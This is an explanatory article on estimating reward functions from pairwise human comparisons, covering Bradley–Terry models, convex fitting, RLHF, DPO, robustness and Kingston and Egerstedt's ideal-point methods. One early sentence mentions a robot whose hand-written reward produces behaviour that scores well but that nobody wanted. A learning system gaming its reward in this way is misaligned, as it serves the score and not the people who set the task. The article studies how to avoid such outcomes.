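# Learning Reward Functions from Pairwise Human Preferences with Convex and Robust Estimators

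## How comparisons become an objective function

Preference learning is a group of statistical and machine learning methods that infer what people want from the choices they make. In its simplest form, a person looks at two options and says which is better. Each answer is a *comparison*, with a preferred option and a rejected one. An estimator uses a collection of comparisons to produce an *objective function*, a formula that scores any option of the same kind, including options nobody has judged. A search procedure can then look for the option with the best score. Food scientists have used preference learning to model people's tastes in beef and cider, engineers to choose movements for animated figures, and AI developers to train language models.

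The methods suit problems in which a designer can recognise a good result but cannot specify it. *Motion Preference Learning* (Kingston and Egerstedt, 2011) gives the example of a robotic marionette that has to imitate a human performer. The puppet can move in far fewer ways than the human, so it cannot copy the performance exactly, and the audience cares about whether it conveys the same emotion. Control engineers normally start from a performance specification, but nobody has one for conveying emotion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty for a robot that scrambles eggs, where a simple formula over its sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. In the paper's experiments, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips without anyone writing a formula for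 a backflip. It learned from 900 comparisons of short video clips, which the researchers judged themselves in under an hour.

### Why not ask for a score out of ten?

Scores can drift from one session to the next, even though they look more informative than comparisons and ordinary regression can fit a formula to them. Díez, del Coz and colleagues point out in *Clustering people according to their preference criteria* that people grade an item relative to the others in front of them, so a sample gets a higher mark among worse samples than among better ones. Psychologists call this a batch effect, and it means that a seven in one tasting session may not mean the same as a seven in the next.

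*How to learn consumer preferences from the analysis of sensory data* uses an artificial example to show how badly this can mislead a regression. Five tasting sessions cover three samples each, and a single number describes each sample. Within every session, samples with a higher number get higher marks. But the sessions with higher-numbered samples happen to have lower marks overall, so a regression line through all fifteen points slopes downwards, wrongly implying that people prefer samples with lower numbers.

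The same paper tests both approaches on real panels, one of 393 consumers tasting beef and one of 14 trainee tasters judging cider. Regression on the marks ranked about 41% of beef pairs and 44% of cider pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for random guessing. A simple scoring formula fitted to comparisons got 31% and 28% wrong. These comparisons were derived from the same marks, paired within each session, so the improvement cannot be due to people finding comparisons easier to make. It probably comes from the pairing, which removes differences between sessions. A regression with a separate baseline for each session might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the paper does not test one.

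More recent studies have asked the same people for both ratings and comparisons. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Agreement between experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on ratings. The experts gave far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the study controlled for this difference by equalising the numbers.

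Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, did something similar with practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers either compared answers or marked them against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. Comparisons recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubrics, and took less than half the time. These correlations somewhat overstate the advantage of comparisons because they pool many judgements. In individual judgements, the better answer won 67% of the time under comparison and 54% under the rubric.

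A drawback of comparisons is that they have no absolute scale. They can show that one painting is better than another, but not that either is good. Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings to provide that scale.

Comparisons also contain errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". An estimator therefore has to allow for some comparisons it cannot fit, and for more of them when the options are close.

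### Features and linear rewards

The estimator needs a description of each option to apply people's judgements to options nobody has seen. A *feature vector* is a list of numbers that describes an option, such as joint angles for a movement or acidity and colour for a cider. The simplest objective function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a higher total is better, this function is a *linear reward*, and fitting it means finding the weights.

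*How to learn consumer preferences* has a small worked case. Two features describe a food product: a percentage p, which consumers like high, and a count of defects d, which they like low. Consumers prefer (100%, 0 defects) to (100%, 4 defects), and they prefer (75%, 1 defect) to (85%, 10 defects). Fitted to a set of such answers, the reward is

reward = 0.41 p − 0.94 d.

The *margin* of an answer is the reward of the preferred option minus the reward of the rejected one. Here the margins are 3.76 and 4.36, both positive, so the formula ranks both pairs the same way as the answers. A negative margin would mean that it ranks the pair the opposite way. The margin depends on the two feature vectors only through their difference, and each answer confines the weights to one side of a plane (a half-space).

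Some authors use a *cost*, where lower is better, instead of a reward. Kingston and Egerstedt use costs, as control engineers generally do, while Christiano and colleagues use rewards. Changing the sign turns one into the other. With costs, the margin of an answer is the rejected option's cost minus the preferred option's cost.

A linear reward can express a preference for a moderate amount of something, as most people have for salt and sugar, because its features can be nonlinear functions of the raw measurements. Díez and colleagues take the share of milk in a café au lait, x, and use both x² and x as features. For someone who likes one fifth milk, the weights −1 and 0.40 give the reward −x² + 0.40x, which peaks at x = 0.20. On the beef and cider panels, allowing squares and products of the measurements reduced the errors further, to about 22% and 18%.

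### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to allow for inconsistent answers is to treat each one as partly a matter of chance. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the standard model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s to rank players in tournaments. It assumes that the probability of preferring option a to option b depends on the difference in reward through the logistic function σ:

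P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance for the option with the higher reward rises to 73% with a difference of 1, 88% with a difference of 2, and 95% with a difference of 3. Elo chess ratings use the same curve, with one unit of reward corresponding to about 174 rating points. Reward differences add, so if a leads b by 1 and b leads c by 1, then a leads c by 2, and the model predicts an 88% chance that a is preferred to c even if nobody has compared them.

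This is a strong set of assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, they depend on a single number for each option, only the difference between those numbers matters, and judgments are independent of each other and unaffected by who makes them. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

When the options are clips of behaviour, researchers usually also assume that the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards at each moment within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this goes wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, because the scrape lowers the total in the second and the crash lies outside the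 first. Most people would presumably choose the second. Knox and colleagues suggest scoring a clip by how far it departs from the best available decisions, and this predicted their human subjects' answers better than the sum did.

The model also predicts that people almost never err when one option is much better, but tired or distracted people sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better option at 95%, however large the difference.

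### Fitting the weights

The natural choice of weights is the one that makes the observed answers most probable. This is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of their probability, which is a sum of *logistic losses*, log(1 + exp(−margin)), one for each answer. The main alternative is the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

| Margin | Chance of the answer under Bradley–Terry | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
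|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.01 | 6 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0 |

The hinge loss is a substitute for the number of wrong answers and is not derived from a model of how people choose. That count jumps from 0 to 1 and is hard to minimise directly. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) describes the hinge loss as a convex upper bound on the count and as central to support vector machines, the method behind the beef and cider results. *Cal-DPO* (2024) describes SLiC, a language-model training method that applies the hinge loss to pairs of responses.

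Both losses are convex, which makes this kind of fitting dependable. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Minimising a convex function over a region without dents or holes is a *convex program*. In such a program every local minimum is a global one, so a solver cannot get stuck on a worse solution.

When the reward is linear, the total logistic or hinge loss is convex in the weights. Let w be the weights and d the features of the preferred option minus those of the rejected one. The margin is w·d, which is linear in w. The logistic loss is convex in the margin because its second derivative, which *RePO* (2025) gives as σ(1 − σ), is always positive. The hinge loss is also convex in the margin because it is the maximum of two linear functions, 0 and 1 − margin. Since the margin is linear in w, the loss on each answer is convex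 in w, and so is the sum over all the answers. This argument needs the margin to be linear in whatever the estimator adjusts, so it fails when the reward is a neural network.

A convex problem can still have many equally good solutions. Adding ten points to the reward of every option leaves every margin unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. When each item has its own score, the usual remedy is to require that the scores sum to zero, as in *Machine Learning Model for Sparse PCM Completion* (2026). Comparisons also cannot determine the weight on a feature that never differs within a pair, such as acidity when both ciders are always equally acidic.

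There may also be no solution. Suppose one set of weights gives every answer a positive margin, as in the food example. Doubling the weights doubles the margins, and the total logistic loss on the two answers falls from 0.036 to 0.0007. Doubling them again lowers it further. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights grow without limit, and the fitted model becomes almost certain of what people will say from only two answers.

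The estimator has to penalise or limit the size of the weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) caps the length of the weight vector, and Christiano and colleagues penalise large parameters. Once all margins reach 1, larger weights do not reduce the hinge loss any further, but many sets of weights may then have the same loss, and support vector machines choose the smallest.

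### Two kinds of convexity

After the reward is fitted, the behaviour that scores best still has to be found. Fitting adjusts the weights for a fixed set of behaviours, while the search varies the behaviour with the weights fixed. Convexity in the weights therefore doesn't make the search convex in the behaviour, and the search can be practically impossible to solve even when the fit is convex.

In the coffee example, weights of −1 on x² and 0.40 on x give the reward a single peak, which any uphill search finds. Suppose a few odd answers lead the estimator to weights of 0.5 and −0.2 instead. The reward 0.5x² − 0.2x has its lowest point at x = 0.20. An uphill search that starts from one tenth milk ends at black coffee, with a reward of 0, although pure milk would score 0.3. The fit was a convex program in both cases, but the shape of the reward as a function of the coffee changed.

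The search for the lowest cost is reliable if the cost is convex in the behaviour and the set of permitted behaviours is also convex. For a reward, the same holds if the function is concave, meaning that it curves downwards. In the coffee example, we can ensure this from the start by forbidding a positive weight on x². This constraint is linear in the weights, so the fitting problem stays convex.

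Kingston and Egerstedt designed their method around this distinction. Earlier work with support vector machines found the rating function by solving a convex program, but used kernels to represent curved preferences. Kernels fit a linear function of a very large set of derived features, and the resulting rating function could have many local optima as the movement varied. Without kernels, the function was linear in the movement, so it kept improving in one direction and had no best point. As a compromise, Kingston and Egerstedt assumed an *ideal point*, an imagined best movement, and used the squared distance from it as the cost, which is bowl-shaped and has one lowest point.

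### RLHF and DPO

Language-model developers use the same two steps on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their answers, usually through the logistic loss, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, drops the separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the penalised training problem has a known solution, and one can turn it round to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

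reward = β log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term is the same for both and cancels in the margin. DPO puts the remaining margin into the logistic loss and adjusts the language model directly. Yang and colleagues call both methods standard and note that developers have more recently begun to build rewards from rubrics too.

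Both the fit and the search normally adjust the parameters of a neural network, so neither is convex. The fit becomes convex if one freezes the network and trains only a last linear layer of the reward model, which is the case Zhu and colleagues analyse.

### Four meanings of "robust"

Researchers in this field often call their estimators robust, but they mean different things by it. For Kingston and Egerstedt, a robust estimate can shift a little without contradicting any answer. They choose the Chebyshev centre of the *feasible set*, the set of all ideal points that agree with the answers. This centre is the point farthest from its nearest boundary. Choosing it guards against small errors in the estimate but offers little protection against a wrong answer, because the false boundary that answer creates can move the centre a long way.

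Resistance to a few bad answers is a separate property. The logistic loss has some of it because its slope never exceeds 1, so an answer with a margin of −50 has hardly more influence on the weights than one with a margin of −5. With a squared error, it would have about ten times as much. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that, for a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry, a Gaussian prior, which penalizes large scores, limits how much one new comparison can change the estimates. That limit may still be large, and the answers most at odds with the fit still have the most influence.

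Random mistakes spread over the whole data set require a different estimator, one that finds the same reward it would have found from clean answers. If 5% of answers are recorded backwards, an option that people truly prefer 88% of the time appears to win 84% of the time, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit to that pair gives a reward difference of 1.68 instead of the true 2. A true difference of 1 becomes 0.89. More data does not remove this bias, because the mistakes change the proportions being fitted. The larger difference also shrinks by a greater share than the smaller one, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not correct the bias.

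Zhu and colleagues account for the uncertainty left by the comparisons. Their method keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the data, scores each policy (a rule for choosing responses) by the weights in the set least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the highest score. They construct a problem with four options in which choosing the option with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons one collects. The shortfall of their cautious method shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. However, the method penalizes options that few comparisons cover, including good ones.

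## Apples and oranges, 2009: a cost that agrees with every answer

An engineer who programs a robot by demonstration performs a movement for it to imitate. As with the marionette, an exact copy is usually impossible, and it is unclear which parts of the movement matter. If the movement opens a door, the robot's hand might need to follow the same path at the same speed, or a scaled version of the path, or it might be enough that the door ends up open. Kingston and Egerstedt's 2009 paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders*, proposed settling this by asking people which of two movements is more similar to the original. They first tested the idea by showing thirteen people photographs of nine apples, two at a time, and asking which apple looked more like an orange. They wanted a cost function that agreed with every answer and could score any conceivable apple, with lower costs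 for more orange-like ones.

### The preference graph

Kingston and Egerstedt list 18 comparisons, covering half of the 36 possible pairs. They give one answer per pair and do not explain how they combined thirteen people's opinions. A group can contradict itself even when each member is consistent, so they assume the members have similar views and treat the group as a single judge.

The answers form a *preference graph*, with a point for each apple and an arrow from the preferred apple to the rejected one. A cost can match every arrow only if the graph has no cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, A would have to cost less than itself. The apple graph has no cycles, which is some evidence that the judgments were consistent. However, answers chosen by coin toss would also have avoided a cycle about 7% of the time (in 18,564 of the 262,144 possible sets of answers).

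Some arrows are redundant. People preferred apple 5 to apple 7 and apple 7 to apple 9, so the answer that apple 5 beats apple 9 adds no constraint. Removing such arrows gives the graph's *transitive reduction*, which here has 10 arrows instead of 18. These ten still determine the order of 32 of the 36 pairs and leave seven possible rankings of the nine apples, out of 362,880. Apple 5 comes first in all seven, and apple 1 comes last. The reduction saves computing time, but it is harmless only if every answer is right. If some might be wrong, the answer about apples 5 and 9 is a useful check on the other two.

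### A linear program for each undefeated apple

Fifteen features describe each apple. Six of them are average colours, measured both as hue, saturation and brightness and as red, green and blue. The others are colour variance, width, height, the ratio of width to height, the length and angle of the stem, the angle and depth of the dimple, and roundness. The cost of an apple is a weighted sum of these numbers. If φᵢ is the feature vector of apple i and ρ is the list of weights, the weights have to satisfy

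ρ·φᵢ ≤ ρ·φⱼ for every answer that prefers apple i to apple j,

ρ ≥ 0, and the weights sum to 1.

Without the last condition, setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the inequalities.

Many sets of weights may meet these conditions. Kingston and Egerstedt choose the set that gives the best apple the lowest possible cost. Since a losing apple can never cost less than the apple that beat it, they only need to consider apples that won at least once and never lost. For each of these, they solve a *linear program*, a convex program with a linear objective and linear constraints, and keep the solution with the lowest cost. In an invented example with 14 options, five are undefeated, so they solve five programs. Among the real apples, only apple 5 is undefeated, so one program is enough.

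A graph without cycles does not guarantee that a cost can agree with every answer. If the preferred apple has a higher number than the rejected one on every feature, no set of non-negative weights can give it the lower cost, even when this is the only answer in the data.

A cycle in the answers forces every apple on it to have the same cost. The inequalities allow ties, so the program may not fail outright. If someone had mistakenly preferred apple 1 to apple 5, that one answer would have forced all nine apples to have equal costs, because every other apple lies on a chain of answers leading from 5 down to 1.

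### Do the weights measure importance?

The program gave weight to five features and zero to the other ten: green (0.285), width (0.283), stem length (0.195), brightness (0.186) and hue (0.051). Kingston and Egerstedt concluded that green was the most important attribute distinguishing the apples, closely followed, "perhaps surprisingly", by width. This reading is hard to justify.

The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. Measuring width in millimetres instead of centimetres makes the numbers ten times larger, so a weight one tenth as large gives the same costs. The paper does not state its units. The weights on green and width are so close that making the unit of width 1% larger would reverse their order without changing the cost of any apple. Changing the units can also change the program's solution, because the weights must sum to one. Multiplying each weight by the amount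 its feature varies among the apples would give a fairer measure of importance, but the other problems would remain.

The weights in this cost cannot be negative, so it can penalise a higher number but not reward one. Oranges are round and their colour contains a lot of red, so people may well have favoured rounder and redder apples. Even if they did, the weights on red and roundness would be zero or close to it, assuming that rounder apples had higher roundness numbers.

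The objective is also strange for this purpose. It minimises the cost of apple 5, so it favours any feature on which apple 5 has a low number, whether or not that feature helps explain the answers. The support vector machines in the food studies used a more natural rule, choosing weights that separate preferred from rejected options by a wide margin.

The many zeros probably come more from linear programming than from people's preferences. If a linear program like this one has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, and common solvers return a corner. With 15 weights, at least 15 constraints must hold exactly at a corner. One is the sum-to-one condition and at most ten are comparisons, so at least four weights would be zero even if people had used all 15 features. The reported solution has ten zeros. If it is a corner, at least four of the ten comparisons must be exact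 ties, and the cost "agrees" with those answers only in that it does not contradict them.

Nine apples are also too few to test a formula with 15 features. If weights could be negative, a weighted sum could reproduce any ranking of nine apples, barring coincidences in the measurements. The colour features also overlap, so shifting weight between green and brightness would probably have little effect on the costs. A test on comparisons left out of the fit would have helped, but the paper does not report one. Kingston and Egerstedt present the experiment as a first step towards robot motion, and concede that comparing apples with oranges may not be a compelling application in itself.

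### From an answer to a half-space

An orange's hue lies between those of a red apple and a green apple, but a cost that is linear in hue always favours one end of the scale. Kingston and Egerstedt therefore also propose a cost based on distance from an ideal point.

Let a be the feature vector of the preferred option, b that of the rejected option, and x the ideal point. The answer means that x is closer to a than to b:

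‖x − a‖² < ‖x − b‖².

Expanding both sides gives

‖x‖² − 2a·x + ‖a‖² < ‖x‖² − 2b·x + ‖b‖².

The term ‖x‖² cancels, which leaves

(a − b)·x > ½(‖a‖² − ‖b‖²).

If n is a − b and c is the right-hand side, the boundary n·x = c is a plane that passes through the midpoint of a and b, at right angles to the line between them. Each answer places the ideal point on the preferred option's side of this plane. For example, if someone prefers (6, 2) to (2, 4), then n = (4, −2) and c = 10, so the ideal point (x₁, x₂) satisfies 4x₁ − 2x₂ > 10.

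The cost is a nonlinear function of the option, but each inequality is linear in the unknown ideal point. A set of answers therefore gives a system of linear inequalities, which convex programming can handle. The feasible set is the region that satisfies all of them. Kingston and Egerstedt's later work on motion starts from this formulation.

Finding a feasible point is not always evidence that people judge by distance. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows that if the number of options is at most the number of features plus one, every possible ranking fits some ideal point, again barring coincidences. Nine apples with 15 features are well within this limit, so the model would have fitted any set of answers without cycles. With only two features it could have failed, because distance from an ideal point could then produce at most 583 of the 362,880 rankings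 of nine apples. This limit is implied by a formula for points in a plane in *Permutations of point sets in R^d* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021).

### An estimate that updates with each answer

Kingston and Egerstedt also wanted to learn from an endless stream of comparisons without storing them. Their estimator keeps only its current guess, g. When an answer arrives, it checks whether g is on the correct side of the plane. If so, g stays where it is. If n·g < c, the guess moves straight towards the plane:

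new g = g + α × (c − n·g) / ‖n‖² × n.

The *gain* α is a number between 0 and 2. With a gain of 1, the guess lands on the plane, and this move is called a projection. With a smaller gain the guess stops short of the plane, and with a larger one it overshoots. In the example above, suppose the true ideal point is (5, 1) and the guess is (1, 1). The guess violates the inequality, since 4 − 2 = 2 is less than 10. With a gain of 1 it moves to (2.6, 0.2), and its distance from the ideal point falls from 4 to about 2.5.

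If the answer is correct, such a move brings the guess closer to the ideal point. Let h be the distance from the guess to the plane. The ideal point is on the far side, so it lies at least h ahead in the direction of the move. With gain α, a step of length αh therefore changes the squared distance to the ideal point by at most (αh)² − 2(αh)h = −α(2 − α)h², which is negative for every α between 0 and 2.

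The guess also has to keep moving until it reaches the ideal point. Kingston and Egerstedt assume that the options in each pair come independently from a probability distribution that covers some region around the ideal point. As long as the guess is wrong, there is always a chance of drawing a pair whose plane separates the guess from the ideal point. The answer to that pair moves the guess closer. In a simulation with two features, the guess moved from (−15, 15) to near the ideal point at (17, 0).

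The theorem allows any sequence of gains between 0 and 2, which is too broad. With gains of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the guess can never move farther than half its original distance from the ideal point. The proof shows that the distance always shrinks again, but it doesn't rule out reductions that become too small for the distance to approach zero. A fixed gain avoids the problem. The usual condition for this type of method, given in *Parallel Optimization* (2026), is that the gains stay at least some fixed amount above 0 and below 2.

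Shmuel Agmon published the update rule in 1954 as a way to solve systems of linear inequalities, as did Theodore Motzkin and Isaac Schoenberg in a joint paper the same year. *A Sampling Kaczmarz-Motzkin Algorithm for Linear Feasibility* (2016) places the perceptron, an early learning algorithm from 1958, in the same family. Repeated passes through a fixed list of consistent answers converge to a point in the feasible set, but *On Chubanov's method for Linear Programming* (2012) notes that the original method was often slow in practice. The point it reaches depends on the starting guess, whereas Kingston and Egerstedt's 2011 paper chooses the centre of the set.

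Even an ideal estimator would need many random comparisons for a precise answer. Massimino and Davenport (2018) prove in *As you like it* that, with suitably spread options and no errors, the number required grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and roughly doubles when the permitted error is halved. The spread matters because nearly all the planes pass close to the same spot if the options are too bunched together, and many planes miss the region where the ideal point could be if the options are too spread out.

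### What one wrong answer does

Each move is guaranteed to help only if the ideal point is on the far side of the plane. A wrong answer means it is on the near side, and the estimator cannot detect this. In the simulated setting, suppose the guess has reached the ideal point at (17, 0), and someone mistakenly prefers (−18, 0) to (18, 0). The plane between them passes through the origin, so with a gain of 1 the guess jumps 17 units to (0, 0). A mistake between (15, 0) and (18, 0) would move it only half a unit. Mistakes between similar options therefore do little harm, but a careless answer to an easy question can undo most of the progress so far.

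Later correct answers pull the guess back, so one mistake in a long stream does no permanent damage. But if mistakes keep arriving at a steady rate and the gain is fixed, the guess never settles. A smaller gain shortens each jump but slows the recovery.

Projection methods for linear equations have the same weakness. *On Block Accelerations of Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Corrupted Systems* (2022) describes corrupted data drawing the estimate far from the true solution. *Weighted Randomized Kaczmarz for Sparsely Corrupted Linear Systems* (2026) explains one remedy, which is to use only equations whose current error is below a chosen quantile of all the errors, because very large errors probably come from bad data. An estimator for comparisons could similarly ignore answers that would move the guess unusually far. To judge what is unusual, it would have to keep a sample of answers, as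 the method in *Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Streaming Linear Systems with Massart Noise* (2026) does for equations, and this would give up some of the memory savings. The filter would also let smaller mistakes through. Correct answers don't move a guess that is already at the ideal point, so any answer that does move it must be wrong.

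## Motion preferences, 2011: when there is a best point

In *Motion Preference Learning*, Kingston and Egerstedt kept the ideal-point model but stored all the answers and took the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, rather than updating a guess with each answer. A single linear program finds this centre and returns a compromise when the answers contradict each other.

### Finding the centre

As before, each answer places the ideal point x on one side of a plane, n·x > c, where n is the preferred option minus the rejected one. The *violation* of the answer at x is

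v(x) = (c − n·x) / ‖n‖.

Dividing by the length of n turns this into a distance. A violation of 0.5 means that x is half a unit on the wrong side of the plane, and −0.5 means that it is half a unit on the right side. The estimator chooses the point whose worst violation is smallest:

x̄ = the x that minimises maxᵢ (cᵢ − nᵢ·x) / ‖nᵢ‖.

At a feasible point, every violation is negative. Minimizing the largest one puts the estimate as far as possible from the nearest plane.

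Suppose someone whose ideal point is (1, 1) gives four correct answers about options with two features:

| Preferred | Rejected | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | x₁ < 2 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | x₁ > 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | x₂ < 2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | x₂ > 0 |

The feasible set is a square with sides of length 2. Its Chebyshev centre is (1, 1), which is one unit from every side, so the worst violation is −1. The estimate happens to be exactly right, although the person never saw that option.

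The maximum in the formula is not linear, but a standard trick gets round this by adding one unknown, z, as an upper limit on all the violations:

minimise z, subject to cᵢ − nᵢ·x ≤ z‖nᵢ‖ for every answer i.

Every constraint is linear in x and z, so this is a linear program. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* derives an equivalent program geometrically. A ball with centre x and radius r lies on the correct side of a plane if n·x − r‖n‖ ≥ c, and the program finds the largest ball that meets this condition for every plane. The radius r is −z.

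### When the answers contradict each other

The program has a solution even when the feasible set is empty, because a large enough z satisfies all the constraints. In that case it returns the point whose worst violation is as small as possible. A positive z means that the answers conflict, and its size measures how much.

Even a simple contradiction can give z = 0, although Kingston and Egerstedt write that z is positive exactly when the feasible set is empty. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the three options do not lie on a line. The point equally far from all three has a violation of zero for every answer, and no point does better, so the program returns z = 0 with all three options tied. Boyd and Vandenberghe treat a result of zero as ambiguous for this kind of test.

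The compromise can be a poor choice even when the person has made no mistake, because the model allows only one ideal point. Suppose someone likes tea hot or iced but not lukewarm, and prefers both 80°C and 4°C to 40°C. Under the model, the first preference implies an ideal temperature above 60°C and the second implies one below 22°C. The compromise is 41°C, which is close to the 40°C the person rejected both times.

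### Other centres

The Chebyshev centre leaves the most room for small shifts, but another point may have a smaller worst-case error. Suppose the answers confine the ideal point to a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). Three reasonable definitions of its centre give three different points:

| Centre | Position | Distance to nearest boundary | Largest possible distance to the ideal point |
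|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev centre | (1, 1) | 1 | 3.16 |
| Analytic centre | (1.33, 1) | 0.8 | 2.85 |
| Centre of the smallest enclosing ball | (2, 1.5) | 0 | 2.5 |

*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) explains that the analytic centre maximises the product of the distances to all the boundaries. Olivier Toubia and colleagues used it in a 2004 method for questionnaires. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) instead recommends the centre of the smallest ball that contains the whole feasible set, because no other point has a smaller worst-case error. In the triangle this point lies on the longest side, so even a tiny move in the wrong direction contradicts an answer. It is also generally harder to compute, because the feasible point farthest from any candidate centre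 is always a corner, and a region with many dimensions can have an enormous number of corners.

A feasible set can also have many Chebyshev centres. In a rectangle 10 units long and 2 units high, they form a line segment 8 units long. If one long side tilts very slightly, the only centre is near one end of that segment, and the direction of the tilt determines which end. A tiny error in the description of one option could therefore move the estimate by about 8 units, even though the estimate is always about 1 unit from the nearest side.

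The centre is also useful for choosing the next question. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, advise people on how to reverse an unfavourable decision by an algorithm, such as a rejected job application. To find the change that takes the person least effort, they ask which of two changes the person would rather make. The unknown is a matrix that determines the effort of each change, instead of an ideal point, but each answer again cuts the feasible set with a plane. They find the Chebyshev centre and ask the question whose plane passes closest to it, so that either answer removes a large part of the set. In the square above, asking about (0, 0) and (2, 0) would cut the set in half. After five questions to simulated people, their recommendations took less effort than those of a standard method on three of four datasets,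 and reversed the decision about as often.

### One program for the cost and the best behaviour

The fitted cost of a behaviour y is ‖y − x̄‖², its squared distance from the estimated ideal point. This cost is lowest at x̄, so the linear program that fits the cost also finds the best behaviour.

The support vector machines described earlier do not guarantee a single peak. A common kernel makes the rating a sum of upward or downward bumps, one around each option in the data, so an uphill search may stop at a peak that is not the highest. Without a kernel, the rating has no peak.

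The bowl-shaped cost function avoids both problems, but it can't represent the tea drinker who likes both hot and iced tea. A kernel method could, though it would make the search harder.

The system may also be unable to reach the best point. A marionette has few strings, and x̄ could describe a movement they cannot produce. The designer then has to look for the possible movement closest to x̄. This is a convex problem if the set of possible movements is convex, but a real puppet's set may not be.

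### Solving the problem for videos

A ten-second video with 25 frames a second and 320 × 240 pixels per frame contains 19.2 million numbers, even in black and white. If these numbers are the features, the ideal point is also a video and the linear program has more than 19 million unknowns. Kingston and Egerstedt show how to reduce the number of unknowns to roughly the number of answers.

The constraints depend on x only through the products nᵢ·x. Moving x at right angles to all the differences nᵢ leaves these products unchanged, and therefore leaves every violation unchanged too. It is enough to search among points of the form

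x = x* + u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u_N n_N,

where N is the number of answers and the u's are unknown numbers. The fixed point x* is the one closest to the origin among all combinations of the options whose weights sum to one. Because it is the closest, it is at right angles to every difference and drops out of the constraints:

minimise z, subject to cᵢ − Σₖ uₖ(nᵢ·nₖ) ≤ z‖nᵢ‖ for every answer i.

This program has N + 1 unknowns. The videos enter it only through their inner products, which one gets by multiplying two videos pixel by pixel and adding up the results. If answer i prefers aᵢ to bᵢ, then

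nᵢ·nₖ = aᵢ·aₖ − aᵢ·bₖ − bᵢ·aₖ + bᵢ·bₖ and cᵢ = ½(aᵢ·aᵢ − bᵢ·bᵢ).

For 12 videos and 20 answers, a computer has to calculate 78 inner products and solve a program with 21 unknowns. The solution is a weighted combination of the videos people saw. In the square example, where x* is the origin, the centre (1, 1) is half the difference (2, 0) from the second answer plus half the difference (0, 2) from the fourth.

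A combination of videos does not always show a possible movement. Averaging a clip of a raised arm with a clip of a lowered arm gives two faint arms. If the features were joint angles, the average would be one arm halfway up. A kernel could also replace the inner products, but x̄ would then be a point in the kernel's feature space, which might not match any behaviour exactly.

Plain distance also gives every pixel the same importance. Morteza (2023), in *Representer Theorems for Metric and Preference Learning*, extends the result to estimators that learn both the ideal point and how much each feature matters. The ideal point can still be a combination of the options, but only if the learned distance determines what counts as a right angle. In Morteza's example, the options are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the ideal point is at (0, t). Under a particular learned distance, the ideal point's squared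 distances to the two options differ by 4t. Moving it to (0, 0), on the line through the options, would make those distances equal, while moving it diagonally to (t, 0) preserves the difference. In the version published in 2025, Morteza reports that an algorithm based on this theory significantly outperformed plain ideal-point methods.

When applied to videos, the Chebyshev estimator may have no centre to find. A dozen real videos will almost certainly be *affinely independent*, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others with weights that sum to one. A linear score can then give the videos any values, so if the answers contain no cycle, some linear score ranks every preferred video above the rejected one. Moving x in the direction that raises this score improves every violation without limit, so the feasible set has no centre. If the answers contain a cycle, the best possible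 z is 0, because some point is equally far from all the videos, as in the example with A, B and C.

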